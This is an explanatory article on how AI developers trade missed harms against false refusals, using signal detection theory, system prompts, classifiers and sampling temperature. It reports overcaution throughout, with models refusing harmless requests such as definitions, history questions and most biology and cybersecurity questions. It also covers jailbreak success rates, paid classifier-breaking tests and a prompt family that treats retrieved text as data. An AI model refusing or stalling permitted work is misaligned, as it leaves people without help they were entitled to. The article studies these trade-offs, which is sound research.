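# Uniform and input-conditional caution in AI alignment: what each costs and when a global setting is unavoidable

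## What is the difference between raising caution everywhere and raising it for some inputs?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with almost anything people do with text, including things that do harm, so their developers make them cautious. Caution here means any tendency to refuse, hold back, defer or stay close to known behaviour in order to avoid harm. A developer can raise it for all inputs or only for some.

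A global setting is a number or text that raises or lowers caution for every input in the same way. Examples include the safety instructions a company places ahead of every conversation (the system prompt) and the sampling temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Input-conditional caution varies with an assessment of the particular request, training sample or user. For example, many companies run a classifier, a separate program that scores each request or response for harmfulness, and block only those that score above a cutoff.

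Raising caution everywhere and raising it for some inputs both increase refusals. A developer therefore can't tell from the number of refusals whether the system has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just more likely to refuse. The downside of extra caution depends largely on which of these has happened.

### The two errors and their costs

A missed harm occurs when a system complies with a request it should have refused. A false refusal, also called over-refusal or a false positive, occurs when it refuses a harmless request or deliberately gives a worse answer to one. Either error rate means little without the other, because a system can eliminate missed harms by refusing everything or false refusals by answering everything.

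Harmful and harmless requests are easier to define than to tell apart in practice, because many requests are dual-use, meaning the same words could serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose. A hospital's security team and a person planning to attack the hospital might ask about a piece of malware in identical terms. Whether a refusal was false then depends on who is asking, which the text does not show.

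Company policy also makes it harder to count how many harmless requests are blocked. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote that it had chosen a "wider safety margin" on cybersecurity for its Claude Fable 5.1 model and that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. It calls a blocked use a "false positive" only if the classifier was not intended to block it. A person with a harmless request is blocked either way, so a count that omits the deliberate blocks understates how much the margin hinders benign use.

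The most visible harm from a false refusal is that the user's work does not get done. Some developers reduce this harm with a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, though the user then gets a weaker answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw Claude Fable 5 fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because a test index contains far more hard science than ordinary use does, so estimates of the harm depend heavily on whose requests are counted.

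Checking also takes computing power, which a classifier uses on harmless as well as harmful traffic. An early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, added 23% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the overhead to 3.5% of that of its own reconstruction of the earlier design. Delay is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for instance by asking what a requested artefact is for before starting work. Such a question may prevent a harm that would otherwise be missed, but it adds a turn to the conversation for every honest user.

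### Counting false refusals

Researchers mostly count false refusals with sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten prompts of this kind in ten types, including homonyms, figures of speech, violence in video games and private details of fictional characters. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, made by small edits such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", to catch models that comply with everything. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 prompts generated by language models. One model wrote toxic prompts and rewrote them into harmless ones, and three others voted on whether each result was safe. About 1,000 of these prompts form a hard subset, and the benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts.

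These benchmarks become less informative as models refuse fewer of their prompts. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same prompts in August 2026. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8%, which leaves XSTest little to measure in such models. The six models still refused 6% to 33% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset and 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer set.

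Those higher figures don't measure the share of ordinary users who are refused, because OR-Bench's hard subset consists of prompts that at least three leading models had already refused. Cui and colleagues also estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their vote are toxic, and selecting for refusals probably concentrates these labeling errors in the hard subset. When a model refuses 6% of that subset, some of those refusals may be correct.

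Measured refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues counted partial refusals separately. The grading instructions in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) count an answer as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-grade scale that runs from a direct answer to a shutdown that blocks even safe neighbouring requests. Crude methods can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan searched for stock refusal phrases at the start of replies and got a refusal rate of 32.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, where two judge models agreed on 20.9%, and 7.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, where the judges found 11.5%.

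A benchmark's refusal rate may include refusals the model didn't write. Anthropic says Opus 5 has some of the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model, and Jordan's figures support this for the model's own replies. It wrote refusals to 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, the lowest share of the six models. But a classifier in front of the model blocked another 17.4%, so retraining the model would do little to reduce the system's false refusals.

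The remaining instrument is production traffic, the requests that customers send. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers in shadow mode for a month from December 2025, recording what the system would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the version published a year earlier. Production traffic has the right mixture of requests, unlike any benchmark, but the requests aren't labeled. The 0.05% includes any truly harmful requests the classifiers caught, so it is an upper bound on their false refusals, and it doesn't measure the harmful requests they missed.

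### Moving along the curve and raising it

Signal detection theory separates how readily a system refuses requests from how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the system scores each request by how harmful it looks and refuses any that score above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests the system refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests it refuses.

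If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these two rates fix two further quantities:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability (d') is the distance between the centres of the two groups, harmful and harmless requests. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres, and lowering it means refusing more of both groups. A system that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. A system that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones looks much stricter, but its d' is also about 2, and only its c differs, at about −1.

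Rearranging the first formula gives z(H) = z(FA) + d'. For a fixed d', plotting H against FA gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the simplest case, changing a global setting moves a system along its curve, so more hits come with more false alarms. Better use of the information in the input raises the whole curve.

A numerical example shows how much this matters when harm is rare. Suppose a model has a d' of 2.4 and its criterion is either 0.553 or 0.302. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), the average criterion was 0.553 under system prompts that stress answering and 0.302 under those that stress refusing, and the 13 models had a mean d' of about 2.4. Suppose also that a million requests arrive and 1,000 are harmful.

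| System | d' | c | Harmful requests refused (of 1,000) | Harmless requests refused (of 999,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.4 | 0.553 | 741 | about 39,800 |
| Lower criterion | 2.4 | 0.302 | 815 | about 66,500 |
| Better discrimination, same false-alarm rate | 3.0 | 0.253 | 894 | about 39,800 |

Lowering the criterion lifts H from about 74% to 82% and FA from about 4.0% to 6.7%. The system refuses about 74 more harmful requests and about 27,000 more harmless ones, or some 360 false refusals for each additional harm it stops. Raising d' to 3.0 while holding FA at 4.0% brings H to about 89%. That stops 153 more harmful requests than at the start, with no additional false refusals. (The criterion falls in the last row although FA has not moved, because c counts from the midpoint between the groups and the midpoint has shifted. Values of c are comparable only between systems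 of similar d'.)

The 27,000 are not spread evenly across users. Moving the threshold changes the outcome only for requests that score between its old and new positions, so the harmless requests affected are those that resemble harmful ones, from people such as security staff, toxicologists and crime novelists. The example is also not a forecast, because its d' comes from test sets full of deceptive prompts, and most real requests look nothing like an attack. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues recorded, a million queries would produce 500 flags in total. The effect of the base rate still applies to real traffic. When one request in a thousand is harmful, even a small false-alarm rate applies to a very large group of harmless requests.

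Published results include clear examples of both kinds of change. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, know when not to act. From one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d' barely moved (1.27 to 1.32), so the newer model was more inclined to act but hardly better at telling when it should. These values imply that it abstained on about 46% of the tasks where it should have, down from 56%, and on 8% of those where it should have acted, down from 13%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also moved towards acting compared with GPT-5.4, but its d' rose from 1.37 to 1.78. Its needless abstentions fell from about 21% to 9%, while correct ones fell only from 71% to 66%.

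A single accuracy figure can hide opposite errors. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. The models' balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, many of them wrongly, so they needed opposite corrections. In the same group's experiments, pushing a model's internal activations in a fixed direction moved the criterion and left discriminability roughly unchanged. Training on correct answers raised discriminability and also shifted the criterion.

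So the distinction between global and input-conditional settings does not exactly match the distinction between c and d'. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models across 168,000 trials of factual questions and found that temperature, a global setting, changed both discriminability and the criterion, because it alters the answer itself as well as the willingness to give it. A claim that a setting only moves a system along its curve therefore needs to be supported by measurement.

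The same framework helps explain an apparent contradiction between studies of whether safety and over-refusal go together. Across 32 models from 2024 and earlier, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the rejection of toxic prompts and the rejection of harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between false refusal and harmful compliance in 21 models with openly available weights. Models that share roughly one curve and differ in their criterion will show a strong correlation, but models that also differ widely in discriminability can show none. On the OR-Bench prompts in the later study, Llama-3-8B falsely refused 11.1% and complied harmfully with 0.3%, while DeepSeek-R1-7B was nearly the reverse, at 0.3% and 29.7%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.8% and 0.2%) and Airavata-7B did badly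 on both (40.7% and 11.7%). Part of the disagreement probably comes from scoring, because Al Hasan and Biswas counted a reply to a toxic prompt as a failure only if its content was unsafe, so a model could pass without refusing. Either way, a high refusal rate alone is poor evidence that a system is safe.

### When is a refusal worth its cost?

The curve shows which combinations of errors a system can reach. Choosing among them requires a judgement about how bad each error is. Let L_b be the loss from refusing a harmless request and L_h the loss from complying with a harmful one, and let p be the probability that a given request is harmful, in the light of everything the system can observe. Correct decisions cost nothing. Complying then has an expected loss of p × L_h, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_b. Refusal is the better choice when

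p × L_h > (1 − p) × L_b, which is the same as p > L_b / (L_b + L_h).

If a missed harm and a false refusal are equally bad, the system should refuse any request that is more likely harmful than not. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/1,001, just under 0.1%, and the system should refuse even a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. With these losses, a system that works correctly can falsely refuse hundreds of requests for each harm it prevents.

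If a missed harm counts as much as 1,000 false refusals, a system that could learn nothing from the text of the million requests above would do about equally badly by refusing them all or answering them all. Because 0.1% of the requests are harmful, either policy would produce a loss equivalent to about a million false refusals. With a d' of 2.4, the loss is about 299,000 at the starting criterion, 251,000 after the global shift to 0.302, and near 230,000 at the best criterion, which is about zero. Better discrimination at the old false-alarm rate reduces the loss to 146,000, which the weaker system could not achieve at any criterion. The global shift is still worth making at this ratio, but it would increase the loss if a missed harm counted as much as fewer than about 360 false refusals. Two developers with identical systems can therefore rightly choose different settings if they disagree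 about how bad a missed harm is.

Under this rule, a single threshold falls short because losses vary from request to request. Help with a pathogen could kill thousands of people, while help with picking a lock rarely does much damage, so a threshold that suits the pathogen is far too strict for the lock. It is also easy to mistake a classifier's score for the probability p. Developers often train classifiers on similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and a score of 0.5 from such a classifier means only that the text is equally typical of both groups. If one request in a thousand is harmful, that score corresponds to a p of about 0.1%. Anyone who sets a cutoff has to make this conversion or choose the cutoff based on the refusal rate measured on realistic traffic.

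Pattern recognition has an older rule of nearly the same form. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, asked in papers from 1957 and 1970 when such a machine should pass a character to a person instead of deciding itself. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of t, Chow's rule is to reject whenever the chance that the best guess is wrong exceeds t. If we treat compliance as the guess and refusal as the rejection, the threshold becomes L_b / L_h. This differs slightly from L_b / (L_b + L_h) because Chow assigns a loss to every rejection, whereas the derivation above assigns none to refusing a truly harmful request. When L_h is 1,000 times L_b, the two thresholds are 0.1000% and 0.0999%.

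Chow's reject option is more interesting as a third action, alongside complying and refusing. Suppose that a closer look at a request is a tenth as bad as a false refusal and always correctly identifies whether the request is harmful. With the ratio still at 1,000, the system should answer at once when p is below 0.01%, refuse at once only when p is above 90%, and check everything in between. Real checks make mistakes, which narrows that band, but if checking is a small burden, it still spares many harmless requests that a two-way rule would refuse.

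Cunningham and colleagues built a production system that raises caution only for some inputs. A linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute, reads the guarded model's internal activations during every exchange. In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined score of the two led to refusals in 0.05% of traffic. The probe could escalate this many exchanges because escalation used some extra compute but did not itself cause a refusal.

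### From every input to a single token

A classifier's cutoff has features of both uniform and input-conditional caution. It is one number for every user, and lowering it produces more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, as raising a global caution setting does. But the resulting behaviour depends on the input, since a request for a bread recipe passes at almost any cutoff. Engineers can change the cutoff, which moves the classifier along its trade-off curve, or improve the score, which raises the curve.

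To separate the two kinds of caution, Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers they compared to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then tested which were harder to defeat. The older design examined prompts and responses separately, while the newer one judged each response together with its prompt. People paid to break the newer system found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. Those counts are small, and the two designs guarded different Claude models. Still, the gain came from giving the classifier more of the input, at the same refusal rate.

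Uniform and conditional caution are thus ends of a spectrum, and interventions can usefully be compared by how finely they distinguish between inputs. Steering vectors and KL penalties are two interventions on this spectrum. A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more. A KL penalty is used in training to penalise the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before that stage of training began. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

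| How finely caution varies | Interventions | What remains global |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: every input alike | Safety system prompt; lower temperature; steering vector added to every request; KL penalty with a single β | The text or number itself |
| By subject | Blocks on most questions in biology or cybersecurity | The list of subjects and the cutoff for belonging to one |
| By request | Classifier with a cutoff; steering that switches on only for suspect requests; training that teaches a model to weigh each request | The cutoff or trigger, and the strength of the response |
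| By training sample or token | KL penalty whose weight varies from sample to sample or token to token | The rule that turns an assessment into a weight |

Blocking by subject amounts to uniform caution within the blocked subject. A model that blocks biology can still answer a request for a bread recipe, but it treats a student's homework and a weapons project alike, so for a biologist the block works as a global setting. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

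A system prompt's text is the same for everyone, but the model reads it together with the request, so an instruction such as "refuse if the request could enable physical harm" can lead the model to judge each request individually. In principle, a system prompt could therefore improve discrimination between harmful and harmless requests as well as shift the criterion for refusal.

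## What does a cautious system prompt change?

A system prompt is text that the developer puts at the start of every conversation. The model predicts each word of its reply from this text and what the user has written. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude website and mobile apps use one to supply the current date and to encourage certain behaviours, such as a standard format for code. Safety instructions work the same way, so the same warnings precede a request for a bread recipe and a request for a bomb recipe. These instructions are popular because they require no retraining, but "be safe" also applies to the great majority of conversations, which carry no risk.

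In experiments since 2023, ordinary safety wording has mostly made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. It has done much less to help them distinguish between the two.

### Llama 2's default prompt

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default system prompt that told the model to answer "as helpfully as possible, while being safe" and listed kinds of content to avoid. When Röttger and colleagues removed the system prompt, the model fully refused 14% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 38%. Partial refusals, in which the model declines and answers in the same reply, fell from 21.6% to 15.6%.

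The default system prompt added almost no safety. Llama 2 fully refused 199 of the 200 unsafe prompts with it and 195 without it, and it partially refused the other five. The system prompt therefore led to four more full refusals of unsafe prompts and 60 more of safe ones. Counting only full refusals, it lowered the criterion c from about −0.4 to −1.1 and d' from 3.0 to 2.9.

The additional refusals were also erratic. Llama 2 fully refused 40% of requests for definitions (such as "What is LSD?") with the prompt and 4% without it. For questions about historical events, the rates were 32% and 4%. With the prompt, the model would not engage with questions that mentioned Hitler, though it explained his reasons for invading Poland when the prompt was absent. Meta removed the prompt from its defaults after criticism, including in an early version of the XSTest paper. Even without a system prompt,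 Llama 2 fully refused 60% of the questions that their context made safe, including one about beating a partner at checkers.

Röttger and colleagues ran the same comparison on Mistral 7B, which refused very little by default, and the trade-off looked much better. A short guardrail prompt raised full refusals from 23.5% to 87.5% of unsafe prompts and from 0.8% to 9.6% of safe ones. On these figures, d' rose from about 1.7 to 2.5, which would mean that the guardrail prompt made the model better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. But the 1.7 depends on two refusals among 250 safe prompts, both of questions about discrimination against nonsensical groups such as grapes. If the model had answered those two, a shift in the criterion alone could explain the result.

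### What happens inside the model

A safety prompt could reduce harmful answers by helping the model recognise harm, or by pushing a model that already recognises harm to refuse. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, using eight chat models with 7 billion parameters each. They paired 100 harmful questions with 100 harmless ones that used the same verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They then compared each model's internal state at the end of the question without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts.

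The harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups in the model's internal representations without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. The prompts moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the model refuses more often, which is consistent with a lower criterion for refusal.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern by comparing 18 models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A simple classifier could detect harmfulness from the models' activations about as well before that training as after. The training mainly strengthened the later computation that turns this information into a refusal.

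A safety prompt can be very useful for a model that recognises harmful requests but rarely refuses them. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Meta's prompt cut one OpenChat model's compliance with harmful questions from 58% to 3%, while false refusals rose only from 0% to 1%. Llama 2, which had undergone extensive safety training, complied with no harmful questions even without the prompt, so adding it only raised false refusals, from 4% to 21%. The harmless questions in this test were short and plainly innocent, so the results probably understate how many false refusals the prompt would cause on borderline requests.

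A shared system prompt can affect harmful and harmless requests differently. Zheng and colleagues left the models unchanged and used labelled examples to train the prompt's numerical form to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. When training started from Meta's wording, the resulting prompt reduced compliance on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, from 10.3% to 1.4%, without loss on a test of general helpfulness. However, the trained prompt is no longer readable text, and producing it requires access to the model's internals.

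### Seventy-two prompts, thirteen models

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured what ordinary wording does across newer models. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each of which gives the model a different priority:

- Answer: help directly when the request is safe.
- Refuse: decline requests that could enable harm.
- Clarify: ask when the user's intent is unclear.
- Safe Help: offer a safe alternative or limited help.
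- Evidence: answer only what the available information supports.
- Hierarchy: put system instructions above the user's.
- Source Isolation: treat quoted or retrieved text as data, not as commands.
- Transform: classify or summarise supplied text without obeying it.

Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague prompt only states the priority ("Avoid helping with unsafe requests"). An explicit prompt also specifies when the priority applies, and the clearest prompts add a fallback for doubtful cases.

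The requests came from three benchmarks: 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, all 450 XSTest prompts, and 2,520 tasks from IHEval, which tests whether models follow the right instruction when instructions conflict. The calculations of d' and c use only the HarmBench and XSTest requests, each of which is either safe or unsafe. Ten open-weight models received all 850 of those requests under every system prompt.

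The table gives partial η² for each factor. This is the share of variation the factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d') | Effect on criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of wording | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The average criterion ranged from 0.302 for Refuse prompts to 0.553 for Answer prompts, and all 13 models had a lower criterion under Refuse than under Answer. Prompt family had a small effect on d' that varied by model. Answer prompts had the highest average d' at 2.46, compared with 2.28 for Clarify and 2.25 for Evidence. The scoring may account for part of that gap, because a model that responds to a harmful request by asking what it is for is counted as failing to refuse.

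The choice of model affects discrimination far more than the wording of the system prompt does. Among the ten models that received every request, average d' ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama 70B to 3.02 for Google's Gemma-4-31B. No rewording of the system prompt raised d' by nearly that much.

Stating more clearly which requests to refuse and which to answer increased refusals but did not reliably improve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Average d' was 2.36 for vague prompts, 2.35 for explicit ones and 2.41 for explicit ones with a fallback, while the criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363. Under the bell-curve model, going from vague wording to explicit wording with a fallback raises refusals from about 75% to 80% of harmful requests and from about 4.6% to 5.8% of harmless ones. This happened even though some of the clearest Refuse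 prompts warn against refusing harmless analysis. These averages cover all eight families, so a particular clear prompt may do better or worse.

The evidence is thinner for the most capable models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose d' and c were calculated from only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore repeated the analysis with all 13 models on the same 28 requests, eight of them unsafe, and again with only the ten fully tested models. Prompt family still affected c more than d', by .215 to .060 in the first analysis and .360 to .063 in the second. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the small samples, but they make the frontier models' individual scores less certain. Gemini's d' of 4.08, the highest of all, is much less certain than Gemma's 3.02.

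These statistics also compare system prompts only with one another, leaving out the condition with no system prompt, so they do not measure the effect of adding one. Each request was a single turn, and each system prompt stressed one priority. A company's real system prompt combines many instructions, and the model reads it alongside earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool output.

### Asking questions and offering safe help

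Besides refusing, a careful model can ask what the user intends, or decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted about 2.4 million replies into six types and compared how often each type appeared under the prompts that asked for it and under all the others.

| Prompt family | Reply it asks for | Share under other families | Share under this family |
|---|---|---|---|
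| Clarify | A question before acting | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Answer | A direct answer | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refuse | A refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Hierarchy | An explicit appeal to higher-priority instructions | 1.32% | 9.12% |
| Safe Help | A safe alternative or limited help | 2.77% | 6.75% |
| Source Isolation | Quoted text treated as data | 0.23% | 0.96% |

System prompts can steer a model towards milder forms of caution. Clarify prompts had the largest effect in percentage points. Safe Help prompts more than doubled the share of replies that offered a safe alternative, but such replies remained rare.

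It is less clear that this softens the trade-off between missed harms and false refusals. A clarifying question helps if it replaces a false refusal or a harmful answer, but it is a nuisance if it replaces a good answer to a harmless request. The shares in the table don't separate these cases. About three quarters of the items came from IHEval, which tests conflicts between instructions, so the shares only partly describe dangerous or dangerous-looking requests.

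The labels are also uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, classified each reply without seeing the request. One human rater checked 105 replies from the three frontier models and agreed with the final labels on 72, including 14 of 15 clarifications but only 5 of 27 safe-help replies. Most of the other 22 had been automatically labelled as direct answers, so the labels may undercount safe help considerably. A developer who hopes to replace refusals with limited help would need to check replies to harmless and harmful requests separately, with a better judge.

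### Cautious prompts for some requests only

Meta used cautious prompts much more selectively in training Llama 2 than in the default prompt it shipped. Its paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it is not. Meta added a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to a request, collected the model's reply, and trained the model to give that reply to the request alone.

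Meta applied this method only to adversarial prompts, those written to provoke unsafe behaviour, because using it on ordinary helpful prompts led to more false refusals and worse answers. Even on adversarial prompts, the added sentence sometimes turned a good reply into a vague one full of generic concerns. Meta therefore used a separate model to score the safety of replies written with and without the sentence, and kept the cautious reply only where it scored higher. The method helped most where the original reply was poor.

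Meta also tried prompts tailored to the type of risk. For misinformation, the prompt named the category and told the model to refute the false claim, give evidence and point to further reading. Such prompts raised safety scores more than the generic sentence did. Tailoring them requires knowing the type of risk, and here human annotators had labelled the input prompts by category.

Llama 2 still refused some harmless prompts after selective training. Even with all its safety data in use, Meta measured false refusals on only about 0.05% of ordinary helpful prompts, but the rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The model also refused 14% of safe XSTest prompts without a system prompt, which is consistent with that pattern.

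Later systems choose the prompt while the model is in use. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to rewrite the numerical form of the system prompt for each request, leaving the main model unchanged. The training rewards refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones normally, while keeping the rewritten prompt close to the original. Across five models of at most 8 billion parameters, the largest gains were 80% in refusals of harmful prompts and 90% in compliance with safe ones. Because these are maxima and each test set included only about 30 safe prompts, they are weak evidence of the false-refusal rate in real traffic.

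Anthropic uses a simpler version in production. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. It stops Claude from responding only in a narrow set of cases. A mistaken flag that adds instructions should do less damage than a mistaken block, because Claude can still answer the request. Anthropic gives no figure for how often these added instructions spoil a harmless conversation.

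Weng and colleagues compared reminders on every request with reminders on selected ones across eight models. Their system, Sentinel, uses a model's activations before the reply begins to measure how strongly the model registers harm and how strongly its later computation favours refusal. Depending on the combination, Sentinel adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, a combined reminder or nothing.

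| Reminder | Jailbreaks that succeed | False refusals on harmless prompts chosen to test over-refusal | False refusals on ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.97% | 88.73% | 0.00% |
| Safety reminder on every request | 30.45% | 85.24% | 2.90% |
| Reminders chosen by Sentinel | 35.17% | 55.72% | 0.13% |

The over-refusal prompts were evidently very hard for these models, which refused nearly nine in ten of them without any reminder. Sentinel's advantage on these prompts probably comes from its reminders to be helpful, which lower caution where a model is likely to be too strict. A system that can only add caution could not correct those refusals.

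On ordinary harmless prompts, adding the reminder to every request caused about 22 times as many false refusals as Sentinel did, though it also stopped somewhat more attacks. At these rates, if 1,000 of a million requests were jailbreak attempts and the rest were ordinary, Sentinel would let through about 47 more attacks than the uniform reminder and avoid about 27,700 false refusals. Sentinel would be the better choice unless one successful attack were as bad as roughly 590 false refusals. Few developers would consider help with minor fraud that harmful, but they might consider help with a biological weapon far worse.

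That comparison uses only one setting for each system. If a blocked jailbreak counts as a correct refusal, the uniform reminder has a d' of about 2.4 and Sentinel about 3.4. Under the bell-curve model, a system with Sentinel's d' could block as many attacks as the uniform reminder while refusing about 0.2% of ordinary harmless prompts instead of 2.9%. Sentinel can reach that point only if its developers can make it add safety reminders more readily without losing accuracy.

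## Does a lower sampling temperature make a model safer?

Temperature takes effect after the model has read the system prompt and the request. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. The sampling software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the temperature determines how strongly the draw favours high scores. Lowering it means changing one number, with no retraining. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses.

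A low temperature makes refusals more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. It makes the model's existing tendencies stronger, including any tendency to refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones, so the effect on accuracy depends on the model.

### From scores to refusals

If token i has the score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Dividing the scores by a smaller T widens the gaps between them, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a larger T narrows the gaps. As T approaches 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

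Suppose for simplicity that a model can only refuse or answer. Its odds of refusal at temperature T are then its odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. If the model refuses 95% of the time at T = 1, the odds are 19 to 1. At T = 2 they fall to the square root of 19, about 4.4 to 1, which is a refusal rate of 81%. At T = 0.5 they rise to 361 to 1, a refusal rate of 99.7%.

| Refusal rate at T = 1 | T near 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
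|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 99.7% | 81% |
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 55% |
| 40% | 0% | 31% | 45% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 19% |

If the first row represents a harmful request and the last row a harmless one, lowering the temperature reduces both kinds of error. Going from T = 2 to T = 0.5 would raise discriminability (d') from about 1.8 to more than 5 and leave the criterion at zero. The model has no new information about the requests, but sampling picks the less probable response less often.

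The middle rows show the risk of a low temperature, which makes some false refusals and some missed harms permanent. If the model refuses a harmless request 60% of the time at T = 1, a user who tries again will probably get an answer within a few attempts, but near T = 0 the model refuses every time. A harmful request that it refuses 40% of the time at T = 1 gets an answer every time near T = 0.

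Real replies are more complicated because a model can refuse in many different words. Suppose that at T = 1 it opens with one of two refusals, each 30% of the time, and with an answer the other 40%. It refuses 60% of the time, but greedy decoding would choose the answer because that is the most likely single opening. The refusal rate at T = 1 is therefore an imperfect guide to what the model will do at temperatures near zero.

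### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen measured how often random sampling changes whether a model refuses, in a study first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures. Each model answered every prompt five times per temperature, using a different random seed (the number that initializes the sampling) each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

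Across all 20 runs, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. The next table shows the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
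| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The labels changed even at T = 0, where the seed should make no difference. One reason is that tiny rounding differences on graphics processors can change which token scores highest. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical replies at T = 0 for only 154 prompts (17.6%). For nine of those prompts, the judge also gave different labels to the identical text.

Many of the changes were between full refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduces the average share of prompts whose outcome changed across the 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%. Responses to copyright requests were by far the least stable, and responses to requests about self-harm were the most stable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clearer guidance on self-harm than on whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful.

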